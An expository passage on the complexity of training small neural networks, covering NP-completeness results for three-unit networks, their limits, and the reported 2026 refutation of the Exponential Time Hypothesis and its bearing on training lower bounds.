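Gaussian elimination solves parity easily, so the difficulty of learning it lies in the training method. By contrast, it may be hard for every algorithm to decide whether a given network has any weights that produce the correct output on every training example. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1988 that this problem is NP-complete even for a network of three units, two hidden and one output, with hard thresholds and binary inputs. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, and an NP-complete problem is at least as hard as any other in the class.

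DasGupta, Siegelmann and Sontag (1995), in *On the Complexity of Training Neural Networks with Continuous Activation Functions*, extended the result to continuous hidden units. Their hidden units return 0 for negative sums, the sum itself between 0 and 1, and 1 for larger sums, while the output unit keeps its hard threshold. They conjectured that the result also holds for the logistic function but could not prove it. It cannot hold for every smooth, bounded activation function, because some highly artificial ones allow two hidden units to fit any data set, so the answer to whether the network can fit the data is always yes.

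These theorems are about worst-case data, so typical data sets may still be easy. They also don't apply if the number of inputs is fixed in advance. In that case, DasGupta and colleagues show that an algorithm can train the threshold network in polynomial time. Finally, the theorems matter only if P differs from NP, meaning that some problems in NP have no polynomial-time algorithm. If so, then on some data sets that the three-unit network can fit, gradient descent must either take more than polynomial time or fail to find the right weights, whatever loss it uses. Kearns's theorem has no such condition, but it applies only to learners that rely on approximate averages.

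NP-completeness does not give an explicit lower bound on a problem's running time. To get one, researchers often assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that the logic problem 3-SAT takes time at least $2^{cn}$ for some $c>0$, where $n$ is the number of variables. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with an algorithm whose exponent is of order $n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also refutes it, and both results have proofs in Lean.

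Any lower bound on training time that relied on the hypothesis can no longer be justified by it, but may still be true. Lance Fortnow makes this point about the hypothesis's consequences in general in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). He adds that the new algorithm does not speed up every problem in NP, and gives the travelling salesman problem as an example where it brings no improvement. The results on three-unit networks do not depend on the hypothesis, so the refutation does not affect them.
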